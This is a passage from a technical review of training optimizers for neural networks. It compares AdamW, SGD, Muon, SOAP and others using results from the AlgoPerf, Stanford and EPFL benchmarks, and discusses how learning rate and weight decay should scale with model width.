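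Optimizers that performed "about equally" could still differ by a modest speedup. Neighbouring learning rates in the search differed by a factor of about 3.2, and changes to the secondary settings could lower the loss by up to 0.02. At a loss of 3, a reduction of 0.02 is worth about 13% of compute, by the rule of thumb for small differences in loss. The comparison did not include matrix-based optimizers.

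Zhao and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network that need Adam's separate scales. They built a version of Adam with a single scale per layer, which performed poorly at first. It recovered most of Adam's performance once they used a separate scale for the weights behind each possible output token. The last layer and the small layers that normalise signals inside the network needed adaptive scales most.

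SGD's disadvantage also depends on batch size. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model on 1.3 billion tokens, using batches of about 33,000, 131,000 and 524,000 tokens. Carefully tuned SGD with momentum came close to Adam with the smallest batches and fell further behind as the batches grew. The gap is already visible at 131,000 tokens, the batch size Zhao and colleagues had used. With batches of only 16,000 tokens, SGD outperformed Adam on models with 410 million and one billion parameters.

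That result has limited practical use for large training runs. The billion-parameter model needed 850,000 sequential steps, and NVIDIA's batches of 50 to 75 million tokens are more than 3,000 times as large as the batches used to train it. Srećković and colleagues put SGD's critical batch size close to 1, so extra chips can hardly shorten an SGD run. SGD may still be sensible on a single GPU with little memory because it stores half as much as Adam.

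The small-batch result also weakens the usual explanations for SGD's failure. Researchers first blamed occasional extreme values in the noisy gradients of transformers. But the same gap appeared in later experiments that used the whole dataset at every step, which removes the noise, and Srećković and colleagues found that noisier gradients make the gap smaller. Other researchers blamed rare tokens, which SGD learns slowly. Srećković and colleagues saw this with large batches but not with small ones, even though the token frequencies were the same.

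Uneven curvature across a transformer's layers is a more promising explanation, since SGD has a single learning rate for all of them. In a simplified quadratic problem, uneven curvature widened the gap between SGD and Adam. But larger batches helped Adam and did little for SGD even when the curvature was uniform, so uneven curvature cannot explain the whole gap.

Srećković and colleagues propose an additional mechanism, using the fact that Adam behaves much like an optimizer that follows only the sign of each gradient. Suppose that a weight's true gradient is g and that the noise from one example has standard deviation σ. With B examples in the batch, the average sign of the estimated gradient is

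erf(√(B/2) × g/σ)

where erf is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. If g is 1% of σ, a batch of 64 examples gives the correct sign 53% of the time, and a batch of 1,024 gives it 63% of the time. The right and wrong moves partly cancel, so the weight's average progress per step grows from 6% to 25% of the full step size.

SGD's average step is ηg whatever the batch size. A larger batch makes the step more reliable without lengthening it. A higher learning rate would lengthen it, but the steepest direction limits how high the rate can go, as in the valley with two weights. Strictly, the formula applies only to the sign-only optimizer, and extending it to Adam relies on the two optimizers being similar.

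### How AlgoPerf works

Nado and colleagues argued that comparisons are not always fair when researchers tune their own baselines, and called for a standard contest. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, now runs one called AlgoPerf. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes its rules and first competition.

AlgoPerf measures wall-clock time on fixed hardware, which for the first competition was a machine with eight NVIDIA V100 GPUs. Each task, or workload, consists of a dataset, a network, a target result on validation data and a time limit. Entrants may change the optimizer, its settings, the choice of training examples and the batch size, but not the network. The organisers also tested submissions on altered workloads, drawn only after entries had closed, to discourage solutions that suit only the published tasks.

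There are two sets of tuning rules:

- **External tuning:** Entrants supply a range of settings that is the same for every workload. The organisers try five settings from it and count only the fastest run. They repeat this process five times and take the median.
- **Self-tuning:** The submission gets no free trials. It can use one fixed group of settings or adjust them during training, but any time it spends on the search counts.

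The organisers combine the workloads into one score with a performance profile, which shows, for each τ from 1 to 4, the share of workloads on which a submission took at most τ times as long as the fastest one. The score is the area under this curve, divided by 3 so that the maximum is 1. Equivalently, it is the average over all workloads of (4 − r)/3, where r is the submission's time divided by the fastest time. A workload counts as zero if r is above 4 or the submission misses the target.

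The table applies this formula to Distributed Shampoo, the winner of the first competition under external tuning. Times are fractions of the time limit.

| Workload | Shampoo's time | Fastest time | Ratio r | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting clicks on adverts | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reconstructing MRI scans | 0.15 | 0.13 | 1.15 | 0.95 |
| Classifying images (ResNet-50) | missed | 0.97 | – | 0 |
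| Classifying images (transformer) | 0.43 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recognising speech (Conformer) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 1.10 | 0.97 |
| Recognising speech (DeepSpeech) | 0.62 | 0.57 | 1.09 | 0.97 |
| Predicting properties of molecules | 0.18 | 0.12 | 1.50 | 0.83 |
| Translating text | 0.80 | 0.33 | 2.42 | 0.53 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.78** |

Distributed Shampoo was the fastest on only two workloads, but it was rarely far behind on the others. The score gives more weight to this consistency than to having the fastest times.

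### The first competition

Ten teams made 18 submissions. Distributed Shampoo, an implementation from Meta that splits Shampoo's matrix computations across GPUs, took 28% less wall-clock time on average than the baseline, a tuned NAdamW, which is a speedup of about 1.39×. Neither optimizer reliably reached the ResNet-50 target, so that workload counts as a tie in the average. Without it, the average speedup would be about 1.46×. On individual workloads, the speedup ranged from 1.05× on one of the speech workloads to 2.3× on molecules.

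An optimizer without any matrix work came very close. Schedule-Free AdamW finished second under external tuning with 26.6% less time than the baseline, or 1.36×. It lets one copy of the weights, z, move without a decaying learning rate and keeps a running average, x, of the positions that z has passed through. It computes each gradient at a point between the two,

y = (1 − β)x + βz

and uses x as the finished model. The averaging takes the place of a falling learning rate, as in Zhang and colleagues' study of critical batch size.

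Schedule-Free AdamW won under the self-tuning rules and was the only submission to beat the baseline, taking 8% less time (a 1.08× speedup). On the seven workloads that both could train, it also took about 10% less time than the baseline that had five tuning trials.

Only one submission, Generalized Adam, reliably trained ResNet-50 to the target. It could switch between AdamW, NAdamW and SGD, so its success is consistent with SGD's good record on image networks. But this is weak evidence, because the baseline and Distributed Shampoo also reached the target in some attempts.

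The 1.39× figure is weak evidence about language models, because none of the competition's workloads involved predicting the next token of ordinary text. The closest task was translation, which also uses a transformer. On that task, Distributed Shampoo was only 1.08 times as fast as the baseline, while Schedule-Free AdamW was 2.6 times as fast.

### The results of autumn 2026

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports on a new edition of AlgoPerf with newer GPUs and a ninth workload, a language model trained on web text. Its results cover only the self-tuning rules, under which each of the 13 submissions had to use the same settings on all nine workloads, apart from the batch size. Some optimizers appear twice because entrants wrote separate versions in PyTorch and JAX, two programming frameworks for neural networks. The table shows a selection.

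| Rank | Submission | Targets reached | Score by time | Score by steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Schedule-Free AdamW, version 2 (PyTorch) | 6 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 2 | AdEMAMix, equivalent to AdamW (PyTorch) | 6 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 4 | NAdamW, earlier baseline (JAX) | 5 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 6 | Muon (PyTorch) | 4 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 10 | Muon (JAX) | 3 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| 12 | AdEMAMix (PyTorch) | 3 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
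| 13 | Single-worker DiLoCo (JAX) | 2 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

The second-placed submission was effectively AdamW. It used AdEMAMix, which adds a second, much slower average of past gradients to AdamW, but it phased that average in over 500,000 steps. The workloads last between about 8,000 and 113,000 steps, so the slow average never had much effect. Another AdEMAMix submission phased it in at a sensible pace and came twelfth. A well-tuned AdamW therefore beat almost every newer method under these rules.

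The overall winner missed the target on the language model. The PyTorch version of Muon reached it in 32% of the time limit, compared with 38% for the submission equivalent to AdamW, making Muon about 1.2× as fast. Muon was also the fastest on molecules and click prediction, but it came sixth overall because it missed five targets.

Some of those misses were narrow. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 10% easier, Muon reached six targets and rose to fourth place, and at 12% it came first. But easier targets are also reached earlier in training. With the 10% relaxation, Muon reached the click-prediction target in 3% of the time limit, down from 53%. Most of the learning rate schedule remains at that point, so an early lead may not last. Muon's first place at 12% therefore partly reflects fast early progress.

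### Scores by steps and by time

Kasimbeg and colleagues also scored the submissions by steps instead of time. On the language model, the NAdamW baseline took 47,039 steps, 1.16 times as many as the 40,724 taken by the JAX version of Muon. But each Muon step took 1.16 times as long, so both finished after 43% of the time limit. Muon's steps took almost twice as long as the baseline's on the click-prediction workload, where large matrices make up much of the network, but only 1% longer on the molecule workload.

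Much of this overhead came from the implementation. In the JAX version, every GPU repeated Muon's entire matrix calculation. The PyTorch version split the matrices among the GPUs and used lower-precision arithmetic, and its scores were almost identical whether measured by time or by steps. Better settings improved the score more than splitting the matrices did. The PyTorch version scored 0.42, compared with 0.31 when it used the JAX version's settings and 0.38 when it did not split the matrices.

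The step scores give no credit for targets that a submission would have reached after the time limit, so they may understate optimizers that need few steps but take longer per step. Submissions also choose their own batch sizes, so fewer steps do not always mean fewer tokens.

### Ease of tuning and peak speed

The self-tuning ranking mainly measures whether one group of settings can work for speech, molecules, images and text. To measure peak speed separately, Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 settings for each of four optimizers on all nine workloads. They scored an optimizer 1 if it reached the target exactly at the time limit and 2 if it needed half that time. The table gives the average scores over the nine workloads.

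| Optimizer | Best setting for each workload | Best single setting for all |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.97 | 0.93 |
| NAdamW | 1.51 | 0.99 |
| AdEMAMix | 1.40 | 0.58 |
| Single-worker DiLoCo | 1.28 | 0.79 |

Muon was 31% ahead of NAdamW when they were tuned separately for each workload, but 6% behind when each used one setting for all workloads. Finding one setting that works across workloads is hard even for the older optimizers. For NAdamW, the best learning rates for the two speech networks barely overlapped, even though both were trained on the same recordings.

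DiLoCo, which wraps an outer momentum step around many ordinary AdamW steps, looked by far the easiest to tune. Only 1% of its settings scored 0.2 or less on average, compared with about 70% for Muon and NAdamW. Much of that difference may come from the range of learning rates searched, which spanned a factor of about 3 for DiLoCo, 500 for NAdamW and 1,000 for Muon.

Muon's 31% lead is also less precise than it looks. When a run missed its target, Kasimbeg and colleagues extrapolated its curve, to as much as twice the time limit, to estimate when it would have reached the target. The average also gives extra weight to workloads on which an optimizer is unusually fast. Still, Muon also did well in other tests with tuning for each task. Kasimbeg and colleagues cite one on diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise, where Muon and SOAP reached much lower losses than AdamW. In another,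 on 17 tabular datasets, Muon was the most consistent top performer.

A developer who trains one large language model does not need settings that also work on MRI scans, so the results with separate tuning better indicate how much speedup remains. Those results still average over nine very different tasks, whereas language-model benchmarks, such as the one by Wen and colleagues, tune every optimizer for language modeling alone.

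## Two 2025 benchmarks on language models: Stanford and EPFL

In September 2025, Wen and colleagues at Stanford and a group at the Swiss university EPFL each published a benchmark that tuned every optimizer for language modelling alone. The EPFL paper, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025), compared a partly different set of optimizers. Both groups found optimizers that beat a carefully tuned AdamW, but the Stanford group ranks Muon and other matrix-based optimizers highest, while the EPFL group puts AdEMAMix and MARS ahead of Muon.

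### The under-tuned AdamW baseline

Wen and colleagues set out to explain why few developers of large models had switched from AdamW, even though many papers had reported speedups over it of 1.4× to 2×. They traced much of the discrepancy to AdamW's learning rate. Many of the papers took their AdamW settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which uses a peak learning rate of 0.0006 for small models. When Wen and colleagues raised that rate to 0.008 on a model with 130 million parameters, each AdamW step became about 13 times longer and training was up to twice as fast.

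A new optimizer that merely matched a well-tuned AdamW would therefore have appeared to be twice as fast in those papers.

Other settings also have large effects on the loss. On the same model at the Chinchilla ratio, AdamW's best loss was 3.529. Switching to Muon lowered it to 3.464, a smaller change than doubling AdamW's batch size, which raised it to 3.611. Cutting the warm-up, the initial period of rising learning rate, from 2,000 steps to 500 ruined the run, which ended with a loss above 7.

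The best settings also differ between optimizers. Lion did best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and Kron with about 0.5, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW. Cautious AdamW also needed different settings to beat AdamW, although *Cautious Optimizers* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presented it as a one-line change that improves an optimizer while keeping that optimizer's best hyperparameters. In Wen and colleagues' runs with 300 million parameters, AdamW reached a loss of 3.263. Adding the one-line change at practically the same settings raised the loss to 3.286. Cautious AdamW reached a slightly lower loss than AdamW, 3.260, only after they raised the momentum setting β₁ from 0.9 to 0.98.

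### Three phases of tuning

The Stanford benchmark covers models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters, trained at one to eight times the Chinchilla ratio on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics. The score is the final loss on C4, a separate collection of web text. The only two of the eleven optimizers not yet mentioned are Adam-mini, which saves memory by sharing one of Adam's scales across a block of weights, and Scion, which applies Muon's update inside the network and a sign-based update to the first and last layers.

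Trying every combination of eight hyperparameters was impractical, so Wen and colleagues used coordinate descent in the first phase. They varied one hyperparameter over a grid of values while holding the others fixed, kept the best value if it helped enough, then moved to the next, cycling through them until nothing improved. They tuned every optimizer this way in six settings: the three smaller models at the Chinchilla ratio, and the smallest model at two, four and eight times that ratio.

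In one example with AdamW, the search began from sensible settings and a loss of 3.298. A longer warm-up lowered the loss to 3.282, and halving the batch lowered it to 3.263. Judging by AdamW's results at other training lengths, that improvement is equivalent to training on about 1.2× as many tokens, comparable to the advantage of a good new optimizer. Coordinate descent can still miss a better combination that requires changing two settings at once.

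The second phase focused on the hyperparameters whose best values change with scale. Wen and colleagues counted a hyperparameter as stable if one value kept the loss within 0.0064 of the best in all six situations. AdamW had four unstable hyperparameters (learning rate, warm-up, weight decay and batch size), while Muon had only the learning rate. They then retuned the unstable ones on the 300-million- and 520-million-parameter models at two, four and eight times the Chinchilla ratio, bringing the total to twelve situations.

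For the 1.2-billion model, even this reduced search was too expensive. In the third phase, Wen and colleagues therefore predicted each remaining hyperparameter h from the number of parameters N and tokens D with the formula

h(N, D) = αN^(−A)D^(−B) + β

They fitted the four constants to the twelve tuned values. To check the method, they ran a full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters and the Chinchilla ratio. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best. They did not run an equally full search for the other optimizers at that size.

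### What the Stanford benchmark found

The table shows final losses for five of the optimizers. Lower is better, and a dash means Wen and colleagues did not train that combination.

| Parameters | Chinchilla ratio | AdamW | NAdamW | Muon | SOAP | Kron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 1× | 3.529 | 3.531 | 3.464 | 3.487 | 3.492 |
| 130 million | 8× | 3.262 | 3.251 | 3.240 | 3.240 | 3.239 |
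| 520 million | 1× | 3.110 | 3.100 | 3.073 | 3.079 | 3.084 |
| 520 million | 8× | 2.913 | 2.907 | 2.900 | 2.899 | 2.900 |
| 1.2 billion | 1× | 2.905 | 2.902 | 2.886 | 2.940 | – |
| 1.2 billion | 8× | 2.752 | 2.749 | 2.748 | 2.749 | – |

The matrix-based optimizers performed best on the small models. Their speedup over AdamW, measured in tokens, peaked at about 1.4× with 130 million parameters and was roughly 1.3× with 300 million and 520 million. Muon, SOAP, Kron and Scion had similar results, although they compute their updates quite differently. Optimizers that treat each weight separately gave much smaller speedups. In slides about the study, Wen and colleagues reported speedups of no more than about 1.1× for NAdamW, MARS and Cautious AdamW, and found no significant difference between the three optimizers' methods of reducing noise.

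The speedup of Muon and SOAP over AdamW fell to about 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters and eight times the Chinchilla ratio (193 billion tokens). They were no longer clearly faster than NAdamW, which needs no matrix operations. The lower loss did not visibly improve scores on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, where AdamW averaged 67.2%, Muon 67.0% and NAdamW 66.7%.

The 1.1× figure is imprecise because it depends on a difference in loss of only 0.004. On AdamW's curve for this model, a loss difference of 0.003 corresponds to about 7% of the tokens. Muon's true speedup would be about 1.03× if poor settings had raised AdamW's loss by 0.003, and about 1.19× if they had raised Muon's by that much. SOAP's result at the Chinchilla ratio suggests that predicted settings can fail, since its loss of 2.940 was well above AdamW's 2.905. However, Wen and colleagues also stored SOAP's momentum at lower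 precision for this model, which may have hurt its performance.

They then fitted a loss formula to the AdamW and Muon runs and extrapolated it to 7 billion parameters. It predicts a slightly higher loss for Muon than for AdamW, 2.573 against 2.571. This gap is smaller than the typical errors of the two fits, 0.005 and 0.003, so the prediction does not show which optimizer would do better. The shrinking advantage may instead come from poor scaling of the hyperparameters, which can make an optimizer's gains disappear, according to evidence cited in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026). In a follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), a version of Muon that holds the size of each weight matrix constant kept a 20–30% speedup at 1.2 billion parameters.

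Muon did best on short training runs, but SOAP and Kron overtook it at eight times the Chinchilla ratio or more. Wen and colleagues suggest that the gradient statistics SOAP and Kron store become more useful over long runs. Muon's early lead is clear, with a loss 0.023 below SOAP's on the smallest model. The later reversal is much less certain. At eight times the Chinchilla ratio, neither SOAP nor Kron beat Muon by more than 0.002, which is less than the 0.003 that Wen and colleagues required before changing a setting. At sixteen times, on the 300-million-parameter model, SOAP's loss was 2.990 and Muon's was 2.991. It would be safer to conclude only that Muon's lead disappears on long runs.

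The ranking also changed during training. On the 520-million-parameter model, the loss curves of different optimizers crossed as the learning rate fell, sometimes more than once. Muon without weight decay improved faster at first, but it levelled off and finished behind Muon with weight decay.

### Claimed and re-measured speedups

Wen and colleagues published the final loss of nearly every tuned run, so it is possible to work out a speedup for each optimizer with their method. For the 520-million model, AdamW's four losses closely fit the curve

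L = 2.796 + 0.314 × r^(−0.474)

where r is the Chinchilla ratio. MARS reached a loss of 2.906 at r = 8. According to the curve, AdamW would need r = 9.1 to get there, so the speedup of MARS is 9.1/8, or 1.14×. The right-hand column of the table gives the range of such values from one to eight times the Chinchilla ratio, except for Sophia, where it gives Wen and colleagues' own conclusion. The claims are as they list them.

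| Optimizer | Original claim | Re-measured speedup in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2× | none of note below 500 million parameters |
| MARS | 2× | 1.05–1.14× |
| Cautious AdamW | 2× | 1.04–1.07× |
| Lion | better than Adam, no single figure | 0.92–1.01× |
| SOAP | 1.4× | 1.2–1.3× |
| Muon | 1.3× to 2× | 1.2–1.3× |

Wen and colleagues describe Lion as at most 5% slower than AdamW, a little kinder than the 8% that these losses imply at worst.

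Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained the large version of GPT-2 in *MARS* and reported that AdamW needed 50 billion tokens to reach a loss of 2.58, while MARS needed 28 billion, a speedup of about 1.8×. Their AdamW baseline resembled the GPT-3 recipe. Wen and colleagues point out that the first version of the MARS paper showed AdamW doing much better with a learning rate of 0.003.

Sophia's result was inflated by incomplete shuffling of the training text. Its developers did tune AdamW's learning rate, but their software left the examples handled by each machine correlated. This made training unstable at high learning rates, so the best rate for AdamW in that software was much lower than it would have been with full shuffling. With full shuffling, Sophia did slightly worse than AdamW in the smallest runs and slightly better in larger ones.

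SOAP's original claim held up best, and its developers were among the few who had tuned AdamW separately. Wen and colleagues' version of SOAP may be slightly weaker than the original, because it splits large matrices into blocks to save memory.

Muon was 1.3× as fast as AdamW in a public contest to train a small GPT-2 model quickly, but Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, reported 2×. Moonshot's AdamW runs used learning rates of 0.0008 to 0.0009 on models with 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters, whereas the best rates in the Stanford runs were 0.004 at 520 million parameters and 0.002 at 1.2 billion.

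Wen and colleagues did not test several other claimed speedups, but they see similar problems in them. The reported 2× speedups of FOCUS and of an Adam variant with a different learning rate for each type of layer were measured against much the same weak baseline. The tests of SWAN (2×) and DION (3×) used fewer tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio, and matrix-based optimizers may have a larger advantage in such short runs. SPlus (2×) was tested with a constant learning rate, which is unusual in practice.

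### The EPFL benchmark

Semenov and colleagues trained about 2,900 models, mostly Llama-style with 124 million to 720 million parameters, in roughly 30,000 GPU-hours. They tested eleven methods: AdamW, AdEMAMix, MARS, SOAP, Muon, Lion, Signum, Sophia, Schedule-Free AdamW, ADOPT and Prodigy. ADOPT is a variant of Adam that reorders its operations to fix a theoretical flaw, and Prodigy is a variant that sets the learning rate automatically.

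They tuned each method on runs close to the Chinchilla ratio and mostly kept those settings for longer runs, with some retuning for the longest. They also varied the batch size much more widely than the Stanford group did. The table summarises the longest runs in each setting. The last row is for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the network's parallel blocks, here two of eight.

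| Model | Batch size in tokens | Longest run in tokens | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 16,000 | 16.8 billion | AdEMAMix first, AdamW second; MARS, Lion and Signum do poorly |
| 124 million | 131,000 | 33.6 billion | AdEMAMix first, with SOAP and Muon close; MARS still behind AdamW |
| 124 million | 262,000 | 16.8 billion | AdEMAMix first, MARS second |
| 720 million | 1 million | about 48 billion | AdEMAMix and MARS far ahead; SOAP behind AdamW |
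| 520 million, mixture of experts | 131,000 | 44 billion | SOAP ahead of AdEMAMix; MARS well behind AdamW |

In short runs of one billion tokens, with batches of 131,000 tokens, every method except Sophia and Schedule-Free AdamW beat AdamW. Many of these leads shrank or disappeared with more training. At 720 million parameters, SOAP was ahead of AdamW up to the Chinchilla ratio and then fell behind.

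"Muon" in this table means D-Muon, Moonshot AI's version, which applies weight decay to all weights. The original Muon doesn't apply weight decay to the matrices inside the network, and it did much worse at every model size. Weight decay also had a large effect on other optimizers. With a decay of 0.5, Lion and Signum beat AdamW with the usual 0.1 on all but the longest runs. But AdamW with 0.5 also beat AdamW with 0.1, so much of the apparent gain came from the weight decay setting rather than the optimizer.

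Semenov and colleagues also examined why Vyas and colleagues had found SOAP to be faster than AdamW. To approximate one of the original experiments, they trained a 583-million-parameter model on 13 billion tokens, with batches of two million tokens. SOAP did better under settings like those in the original code, but AdamW overtook it after they lowered the final learning rate from 10% of the peak to 1%, raised the weight decay to 0.1 and removed an extra term from the loss. This fits poorly with the Stanford result, in which SOAP kept a speedup of at least 1.2× over a thoroughly tuned AdamW at almost the same model size.

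### Why the two rankings differ

The benchmarks disagree partly because they tested different optimizers. Wen and colleagues did not include AdEMAMix, so their results are not evidence against its first place in the EPFL benchmark. Semenov and colleagues left out NAdamW, Kron and Scion. The two benchmarks directly conflict on MARS and Muon. Muon beat MARS at every training length in the Stanford runs at 520 million parameters, while MARS finished well ahead of Muon in the EPFL runs at 720 million parameters.

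Wen and colleagues attribute the difference largely to batch size. The EPFL group did its most thorough tuning on the smallest model, with batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, while the Stanford group tuned with batches of at least 400,000. Wen and colleagues had a practical reason to use large batches, since they trained on 128 of Google's TPU chips, equivalent to about 12 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, and smaller batches would have left some of that capacity idle. The EPFL experiments appear to have used between one and eight H100s. AdEMAMix and MARS both average out noise in some form, which should help them when batches are small. Wen and colleagues also report in their slides that Muon's lead over AdamW widens as batches grow.

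Batch size is a plausible reason for AdEMAMix's success and for Muon's modest results on small batches, but this explanation does not fit MARS. In the EPFL runs, MARS did poorly with batches of 16,000 tokens and improved as the batches grew. It did best against Muon at 720 million parameters with batches of a million tokens, about the batch size used at Stanford.

The learning rates are a better explanation for that result. For their 520-million-parameter models, Wen and colleagues generally found the best rates between 0.004 and 0.008. The EPFL group used 0.001 to 0.002 for its larger models. It carried these rates over from smaller models and, for some optimizers, did not retune them. In its sweep on the 124-million-parameter model, D-Muon and SOAP did best at 0.002, the highest rate tried, so their best rates may be higher still. MARS did about equally well at every rate in the sweep.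 A range that stops too low could therefore have favoured MARS by hurting D-Muon and SOAP while leaving MARS almost unaffected.

The learning rate for the embeddings, the first-layer weights that Muon leaves to AdamW, may also have mattered. Wen and colleagues tuned it separately, which improved Muon's results. At 1.2 billion parameters, they used 0.0012 for the AdamW part and 0.004 or 0.008 for the matrices. In the EPFL benchmark, the original Muon had a separate learning rate but no weight decay on the matrices, while D-Muon had the weight decay but no separately tuned rate.

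These differences in tuning make Stanford's ranking of Muon above MARS more credible for batches of around half a million tokens or more. But the models also differed in training text and input length (512 tokens at EPFL, 4,096 at Stanford), which could help explain the disagreement. Repeating the EPFL comparison at 720 million parameters with higher learning rates would directly test whether tuning explains it.

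### Limits that both benchmarks share

Both benchmarks are small by the standards of current training runs. Stanford's largest model has 1.2 billion parameters, and its longest run used 193 billion tokens. EPFL's largest has 720 million parameters, and its longest run used about 48 billion tokens. In NVIDIA's experiments in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, which trained models with several billion parameters on up to trillions of tokens, SOAP and Muon consistently outperformed AdamW. With batches of up to 100 million tokens, AdamW's results deteriorated while SOAP's and Muon's held up. The Stanford and EPFL comparisons could not have detected this advantage because they used batches of at most a few million tokens.

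Neither group ranked optimizers by training time, and Wen and colleagues count tokens instead. They expect a good implementation of a matrix-based optimizer to add at most 10% to the time per step, but an overhead of 10% would cancel a token speedup of 1.1×. Semenov and colleagues timed their optimizers separately, on one GPU, and found that all took about equally long per step except SOAP, which slowed down noticeably as models grew. They used batches of only 16 sequences, which exaggerates the slowdown.

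The rankings also don't account for the work of tuning. They compare each optimizer at its best, after a search that few developers could run on a large model. Akhtar and colleagues estimated the effect of skipping that search by drawing one configuration at random from a pool of candidates for each optimizer. Judged by the loss over the whole run, the random choice was on average 13.7% worse than the best configuration in the pool for Muon and 7.5% worse for AdamW. A developer who can try only a few settings may therefore gain less from Muon than either benchmark suggests, unless someone else has already found good settings for a similar model.

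## Whether the advantage shrinks as models grow

The largest language models have hundreds of times as many parameters as the models in the Stanford and EPFL benchmarks. In the Stanford runs, Muon's speedup fell from 1.4× on the smallest model to 1.1× on the largest. If that decline continues, matrix-based optimizers will save almost nothing in the most expensive training runs. If the speedup stays constant instead, they will save the same fraction of the cost at every scale, which amounts to much more money in those runs.

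Three months after the Stanford benchmark, Qiu and colleagues reported that the speedup stayed constant as models grew. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo each had a compute multiplier of about 1.4 over AdamW on models with 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their networks have the same widths and depth as Stanford's, and the parameter counts differ mainly because Qiu and colleagues include the first and last layers. They suspect that the two groups' results differ because of how researchers choose settings for models too large to tune directly.

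### How the learning rate should change with width

A model's width is the number of values that each layer passes to the next. Maximal update parameterization (μP) is a set of rules that adjust the learning rate to the width, so that a rate tuned on a narrow model also suits a wide one. It mainly requires that one training step change each of a layer's outputs by about the same amount at every width. If the change grows with width, wide models become unstable, and if it shrinks, they learn too slowly.

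A square layer of width d has output Wx, where the entries of x have a typical size of 1. A step changes W by −ηu, so it changes the output for another input x′ by −ηux′. The rule for each optimizer follows from how ux′ grows with d.

1. For a single training example, the gradient is G = δxᵀ, where δ lists how strongly the loss depends on each output.
2. AdamW's first update keeps only the signs of G. Each entry of ux′ is then, up to its sign, the sum of sign(xⱼ)x′ⱼ over all d inputs. Different texts produce correlated signals inside a network, so these terms mostly add up and the sum is proportional to d. AdamW's learning rate should therefore shrink as 1/d.
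3. Muon sets the only singular value of G to 1, which gives u = δxᵀ/(‖δ‖‖x‖) and ux′ = (δ/‖δ‖) × (xᵀx′/‖x‖). The entries of δ/‖δ‖ have a typical size of 1/√d, while xᵀx′ is proportional to d and ‖x‖ to √d. The width cancels out, since (1/√d) × (d/√d) = 1, so Muon's learning rate should stay the same.

For a layer that is not square, Muon's learning rate should be proportional to √(outputs/inputs). Qiu and colleagues found that the best learning rates for their smallest model, which is 512 wide, were 0.004 for AdamW and 0.008 for Muon. At a width of 1,536, the rules give hidden layers a learning rate of about 0.0013 with AdamW and still 0.008 with Muon.

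The calculation describes a very wide network early in training, and real networks can depart from it. In tests at widths from 128 to 4,096, the best learning rate for SOAP and for Shampoo with grafting still changed with width, even under μP. Qiu and colleagues found two remedies. Blocking runs the optimizer separately on blocks of fixed size, so a wider layer has more blocks, not larger ones. Spectral normalisation estimates the largest singular value of each update and rescales the update so that this value is √(outputs/inputs). This requires only two matrix-vector products per layer at each step. It brought no further gain in the main experiments, which already used blocks of 512 × 512.

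In the same kind of test, two published rules for Muon failed to keep the best learning rate stable across widths. Essential AI's rule applied Adam's 1/width scaling to Muon, and Moonshot AI's rule scaled Muon's updates to match the typical size of Adam's. Moonshot also changed the batch size and training length as its models grew, which may explain why its rule still worked in its own runs.

### Weight decay and the vanishing speedup

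Weight decay removes a fraction ηλ of each weight at every step. Qiu and colleagues found experimentally that this fraction should scale as 1/width for both AdamW and the matrix-based optimizers, although they cannot fully explain why.

The common practice of keeping the weight decay coefficient λ fixed as models grow therefore favours AdamW. AdamW's learning rate η shrinks as 1/width, so ηλ shrinks as it should. Muon's learning rate stays constant, so ηλ does too, and a model three times as wide gets three times as much weight decay as it should.

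When Qiu and colleagues kept the learning rate and the weight decay per step fixed as models grew, the speedups of Muon, SOAP and Shampoo shrank rapidly. Correcting only one of the two recovered part of the lost speedup. Scaling both as 1/width, which suits AdamW, left Muon with a speedup below 1.1× at 1.4 billion parameters.

The corrected settings appear close to optimal. Halving or doubling the learning rate or weight decay on the larger models never lowered the loss by more than 0.1%, which is about how much identical runs differ. But the best learning rate fell slowly as models grew, so Qiu and colleagues warn that their rule may fail at larger scales. They also used small batches of 131,000 tokens, and expect larger batches to increase the advantage of matrix-based optimizers.

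Muon's advantage may not be quite constant. In a separate experiment, Qiu and colleagues fixed the compute budget and let each optimizer use its own best model size. At the budgets of the 190-, 380- and 640-million-parameter models, Adam's losses were 3.226, 2.996 and 2.850, and Muon's were 3.157, 2.943 and 2.806. Connecting Adam's points with straight lines on logarithmic axes gives compute multipliers of about 1.5, 1.45 and 1.4 for Muon. The last value is probably a little low, because it extends Adam's line past its final point, where the true curve should be flatter. These numbers fit a gentle decline about as well as they fit no decline.

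Weight decay could also partly explain why Stanford found a speedup of only 1.1×. Wen and colleagues adjusted Muon's learning rate to the size of the model, but they stopped retuning its weight decay after the first phase, while they continued to adjust AdamW's. In the longest runs at 1.2 billion parameters, Muon's lead was smaller than the loss difference their stability test allowed, so an error within that tolerance could have hidden more than half of Muon's true lead.

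### Hyperball

The Stanford group has since reached a similar conclusion. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* links the shrinking speedups to the standard use of constant weight decay and proposes a replacement called Hyperball.

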